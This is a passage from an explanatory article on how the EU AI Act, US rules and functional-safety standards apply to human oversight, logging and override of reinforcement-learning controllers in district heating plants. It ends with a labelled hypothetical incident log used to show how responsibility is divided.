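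The Act divides its duties mainly between the *provider*, which places a system on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. For a heating plant, these are usually the controller's supplier and the heating company. The Act's term "operator" covers these companies, not the person on shift, and the Act places no duties directly on that person.

### What a high-risk controller has to allow

Article 14 requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the people assigned to this task must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

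- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The article mentions "human-machine interface tools" but not a dashboard. The seven-part screen described earlier is therefore one way to provide these abilities, and a printed manual and a well-placed switch might be enough for a slow, simple plant. Naming abilities instead of devices makes sense for a law that also covers recruitment software, but it leaves a heating company with no minimum equipment requirement to cite when it buys a controller.

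Two of the abilities need some care in a plant. Awareness of automation bias is weak protection, because operators can be fully aware of it and still accept wrong recommendations. In a heating plant in January, the "stop" button has to start the fallback controller, because a halt isn't a safe state.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor the systems' operation. The Act specifies what logs must contain at minimum for remote biometric identification, but not for controllers. A supplier could therefore record what the plant did but omit the controller's commands, which engineers need to interpret an override.

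Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that create risks, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. They must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose network has no such ability has little to describe.

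Annex IV of the Act requires a provider's technical documentation to state what the system is designed to optimise for and how much the different parameters matter. For an RL controller, this almost certainly means the reward function and its weights. However, the documentation is for the authorities and the bodies that assess the system, not the operator. A heating company that wants to read it should secure access in the contract, perhaps by asking for a Reward Report.

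Article 26 requires the deployer, here the heating company, to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company is responsible for the quality of input data as far as it controls them. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months. The requirement to give staff authority is the most likely to cause trouble in practice, because a company that makes them justify every override beforehand arguably doesn't meet it.

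### Later dates, and controllers that keep learning

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act without changing them. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts and pressure equipment. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed whether or not technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't count on another extension.

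Standards are only starting to arrive. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported in December that the first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286:2026. Companies that follow a harmonised standard get a presumption of compliance. EN 18286:2026 covers the provider's internal quality management under Article 17 but doesn't specify what an operator must be able to see. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published an advisory guideline to Article 14, which covers human oversight.

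A high-risk system already on the market before the Act's cut-off date for such systems is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It's unclear whether retraining a controller with a new reward counts as such a change. Retraining may completely change the plant's behaviour while leaving the program code the same, and the Act's duties concern behaviour. I would be surprised if a court looked only at the code, but nobody has tested this.

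Retraining can also change who is responsible. A deployer that makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The Act exempts changes that the original provider determined in advance and documented when it first assessed the system. So a heating company can let a controller learn within limits the supplier planned for, but it may become a provider if its own engineers retrain the policy every summer on the override log. The European Parliament and Council have now specified that the original provider must then supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one.

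The Omnibus also placed AI in machines mainly under the Machinery Regulation instead of directly under the AI Act. The Commission must add matching safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. That regulation already provides for software-based safety systems to keep data on their safety decisions for a year, twice the AI Act's minimum.

The AI Act requires very little for a controller outside the high-risk category. The controller's provider and deployer must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but since the Omnibus they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

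### Is an energy saver a safety component?

Most of these duties therefore depend on how the system is classified. Annex III covers AI systems intended as *safety components* in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, electricity and heating. An RL controller that sets the outgoing water temperature in a district heating plant only to save gas falls under this entry only if it counts as a safety component.

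The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, exclude from the high-risk category systems that merely optimise efficiency or cost without directly protecting the infrastructure. For example, a program that helps optimise a power grid by forecasting demand is excluded because separate systems handle the core safety functions. Assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The category covers only companies that a member state has designated as critical under a separate directive on resilience. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the result as a narrow gateway.

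Recital 55, which explains this category in the Act's preamble, supports the same reading. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in data centres. Oddly, this means that the more a heating network depends on its RL controller for ordinary running, the less the controller resembles the recital's safety component.

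The case for yes rests on the definition of a safety component, which covers any component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property. The Omnibus kept both alternatives. It added that systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. This exclusion and its exception apply to the whole Act. The Commission's draft predates them, and the only test in its chapter on critical infrastructure is whether a component fulfils a safety function.

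The companion chapter on products, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), does use the failure test, and its two examples resemble our plant. Software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance may be a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or a fire, even though its purpose is efficiency. Software that optimises heating schedules is not a safety component if its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills. The danger must also be more than a theoretical possibility.

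The amended Act classes systems that are dangerous when they fail as safety components, so a supplier who intends such a system for a heating network arguably intends a safety component for it. The supplier could still object that Annex III covers only systems *intended* as safety components, and that nobody intended this one to protect anything. That reading isn't absurd, but I find it weaker because it would leave the exception with almost no effect on infrastructure.

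| Version of the controller | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Chooses setpoints within PLC limits, and an independent fallback can keep everyone warm | Not high-risk |
| Same task in a designated network, but no fallback could prevent a dangerous loss of heat | Disputed: outside under the draft guidelines, probably high-risk under the amended Act |
| Same task and same danger, but the network isn't designated as critical | Outside Annex III on the Commission's reading |
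| Also closes valves when it detects dangerous pressure, in a designated network | High-risk |
| Adjusts a burner's air supply, and its failure could produce carbon monoxide | Possibly high-risk through the product laws in Annex I, if the burner needs third-party assessment |

The third row is hard to defend on safety grounds, since the residents of both towns would be equally cold. It also means that a supplier may not know whether its product will end up in the high-risk category, because the European Commission accepts that a company designated as critical needn't tell its suppliers. The Commission responds that such companies can require compliant products in their contracts without saying why.

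Some of the draft's other examples are hard to reconcile. In one, detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load and stability is high-risk, but in another, detecting anomalies for a human operator to check is not. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge. The Commission has promised the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. Until then, a supplier with a controller in the second row would be wise to treat it as high-risk.

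Even if the system were classified as high-risk, Article 86 wouldn't entitle residents to an explanation when their radiators went cold. It gives people that right when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them, but it expressly excludes critical infrastructure. The night-shift staff who supervise the system couldn't use it either, because the right belongs to the people affected by the decision.

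### American rules and proposals for aviation

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, which includes RL controllers. The principles are voluntary, but they are the most directly relevant advice for a plant owner. The agencies advise companies to understand AI's particular risks, check whether a plant needs AI at all, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. They list poor explainability and the loss of operators' skills among the risks, and leave responsibility for safety with people.

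Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mostly limits government restrictions on computing. It also requires a company whose critical infrastructure is wholly or partly controlled by AI to develop a reasonable risk-management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST. A company could comply without ever testing the off switch its policy describes.

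California's SB 833, which did not become law, would have gone much further. It would have required state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure to have trained people monitor the AI and approve its proposed actions before execution. This would have come close to banning RL controllers that act every few minutes from such use, given the workload that led Google to drop such approvals.

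The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for power grids that are mandatory in the United States. The standards have no special rules for RL, but they affect how a grid company can use it. One requires certified people at the desks where real-time reliability tasks are carried out, so a company can add an RL adviser to the control room but can't replace the certified staff with it. Another requires a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm processor fails. NERC has also published a non-binding white paper on AI in real-time operations.

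The European aviation regulator EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. Its concept paper from the year before distinguished AI that assists a person, AI that works in a team with a person, and more autonomous AI, and gave guidance for the first two. The paper covered supervised and unsupervised learning but left RL for later, so it offers no RL-specific guidance for certifying an agent for air traffic control. The AI Act's requirements will apply to aviation indirectly, because the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules.

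### Standards that assume the controller will fail

Engineers who build plant safety systems take a different approach that hardly involves explanation. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries. Both classify a protective function by how often it fails when the plant needs it. This probability of failure on demand (PFD) determines the *safety integrity level* (SIL). At SIL 1 the function fails between one time in 10 and one in 100, at SIL 2 between one in 100 and one in 1,000, and at SIL 3 between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

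The owner first decides how often a disaster is tolerable. The required protection then follows from

$$\text{PFD} \le \frac{\text{tolerable frequency of the disaster}}{\text{frequency of dangerous demands}}$$

Under IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous demands less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless they built it to that standard. An RL controller counts as an ordinary control system. Suppose the tolerable frequency of a boiler explosion is once in 10,000 years. With one dangerous demand every 11 years, the pressure cut-out may fail at most about once in 900 demands, which is SIL 2. If the RL controller pushed the boiler to the cut-out once a year, the cut-out could fail at most once in 10,000 demands, which requires SIL 3 and costs considerably more.

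This calculation can be done without understanding the policy, but someone has to count how often the cut-out acts. IEC 61511 requires companies to compare this actual demand rate with the one they assumed. After a switch to an RL controller, the actual rate may be the most useful number in the log. IEC 61511 also keeps the safety system separate from ordinary control, as in the Simplex architecture. Putting a neural network inside the safety system is much harder. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

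ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) deals specifically with AI, but it is a technical report and so contains no requirements. It sorts uses of AI by their relation to a safety function: the AI can be part of the function, be used only to develop it, be outside it but able to affect it indirectly, or be outside it and separated well enough to have no effect. Most RL controllers in heating plants fall into one of the last two categories, depending on whether the PLC's protection is really independent of the controller.

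ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) covers *controllability*, the property that lets a person or another system intervene in an AI system. It treats a takeover as a process that takes time and resources, during which it may be unclear who is in control, and it describes how to test whether the transfer works. Of all the documents here, it comes closest to addressing the question about minutes from the earlier section on takeovers.

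| Document | Status | Explanation | Override | Logs | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployer must be able to interpret the output | Disregard, reverse or stop, ending in a safe state | Automatic, kept at least six months | Provider designs, deployer staffs and monitors |
| EU AI Act, other controllers | Binding | None | None | None | Both support AI literacy |
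| CISA and partners | Guidance | Treats poor explainability as a risk | Human oversight and fail-safes | Monitoring of the AI | Plant owner and its people |
| Montana, 2025 | Binding in the state | None specified | None specified | None specified | Deployer writes a risk policy |
| California SB 833 | Not law | Training for overseers | Approval before action | Not its main subject | State agency |
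| NERC standards | Binding in the US | No special rule for AI | Certified people act in real time | Evidence of compliance | Grid company |
| EASA proposals | Not yet law | Suited to the user and the task | Depends on the level of AI | Data for monitoring and investigation | Company seeking approval |
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them | None for ordinary control | Independent safety system | Demands and failures of the safety system | Organisation in charge of each phase |
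| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information only | Discussed as a factor in risk | Conventional safety functions around the AI | No requirement | No requirement |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Voluntary | State of the system must be observable | Tested transfer of control | Not its main subject | Depends on who holds control |

The safety standards can be met without any explanation of what the controller does, and a controller with excellent explanations could still have a cut-out that fails one time in five. A buyer needs to ask about both explanations and safety, since no single row covers them.

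### Oversight and the moral crumple zone

When the law demands human oversight, the person overseeing the system may be blamed if that oversight fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human in a highly automated system takes the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over what happened. She argued that this protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

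One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve was no longer receiving power to stay open. Public accounts put much of the blame on the operators. An RL controller's dashboard that displays commands without measured positions could mislead operators in the same way, and the controller's log would then look like proof of their mistake.

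In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors. He said that requiring oversight then does harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and lets vendors and agencies pass on responsibility for it. A speaker in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

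Green wrote about government decisions on people, where the right decision is often disputed. Oversight of a heating plant is easier to test, because the water is either warm enough or it isn't, and trainers can stage a fault and time the response. A good reply to the criticism is therefore to keep the duty but have the law count a person as a safeguard only for faults that crews have shown they can catch in time. Green's own remedy was similar. He wanted institutions to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works before they use the algorithm, and to open that evidence to public review.

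How much testing would it take? If crews handle every one of *n* independent, unannounced drills, the owner can be 95% confident that they fail less than a share *p* of the time once

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

For *p* = 10%, that takes 29 drills without a failure, which five crews could complete in a year with six drills each. For *p* = 1%, it takes 299, far more than most plants could run. Process-safety engineers have reached a similar limit from experience. They commonly assume that an operator who responds to an alarm reduces a risk by no more than a factor of ten.

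An employer could use a passed drill as evidence against an operator who later misses a real fault, although a staged fault on a quiet afternoon is easier to catch than a real one at 3 am. The test protects people only if a failed drill counts against the oversight arrangement, so that the owner must add an automatic fallback or stop using the controller, not just retrain the operator. Article 14 doesn't require this. It requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which allows for performance tests, but it sets no pass mark.

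### One cold night in the logs

An invented incident shows how the duties divide. In January 2029, an RL controller runs a designated district heating network. No backup can keep the hospital warm, so the supplier has classed the controller as high-risk. The combined logs of the controller and the plant read as follows:

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 20 November | Heating company lowers the hospital alarm from 75 °C to 70 °C after too many false alarms |
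| 1.50 am | Outdoor sensor reads −3 °C, weather service reports −12 °C |
| 2.10 am | Controller stops boiler 2; PLC blocks a restart for two hours to limit wear |
| 2.50 am | Water at the hospital falls below 75 °C |
| 3.20 am | Water falls below 70 °C; alarm sounds |
| 3.29 am | Operator switches to the old rules, which request boiler 2; PLC refuses |
| 4.10 am | Boiler 2 starts |
| 5.00 am | Water at the hospital is back above 70 °C |

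Nothing the operator did after the alarm could have restarted boiler 2 before 4.10 am, even if she had pressed the button the instant it sounded. A hurried summary would say that she took nine minutes to react and the hospital was cold until five, which is accurate but makes her take the blame for a delay she could not have shortened.

Under Article 26, the heating company is responsible for the sensor because it controls that input data. The supplier shares that responsibility if its instructions didn't mention that the policy relied on one outdoor reading. The supplier is mainly responsible for the boiler shutdown. Its controller stopped the boiler on a night when the fallback needed it, nobody could restart it for two hours, and neither the supplier's risk assessment nor its override design allowed for this. If the heating company's engineers had set the two-hour block without telling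 the supplier, more of the responsibility would fall on the company.

If the alarm had been set at 75 °C instead of lower, it would have sounded half an hour earlier. That would have given the hospital more time to move patients, but it wouldn't have released the boiler. The company should answer for the lost half hour, not the whole outage.

The entry for 3.29 am proves that an override took place, but not that it could have worked. A commenter on a Commission forum points out in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* that few tools record whether a decision was still reversible when the person stepped in. One more field in the 2.10 am entry, stating that boiler 2 was unavailable until 4.10, would have been enough to show this. If the operator had seen the same field on her screen, she might have objected before the alarm.

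If the outage seriously harmed a patient, the company has to inform the supplier immediately, and then the authorities. The supplier must report the incident within 15 days, or 10 if someone died. A two-day limit applies to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but this outage probably doesn't qualify, since the heat came back. The patient could also claim compensation from the supplier under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient would have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not negligence.

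Suppose the patient's lawyer asks for the logs in June. The company must still have the controller's entries from January. But the alarm was changed in November, more than six months earlier, in the plant's ordinary control system, which Article 12 may not cover. The company could therefore lawfully have deleted the only entry showing why nobody called the operator at 2.50.
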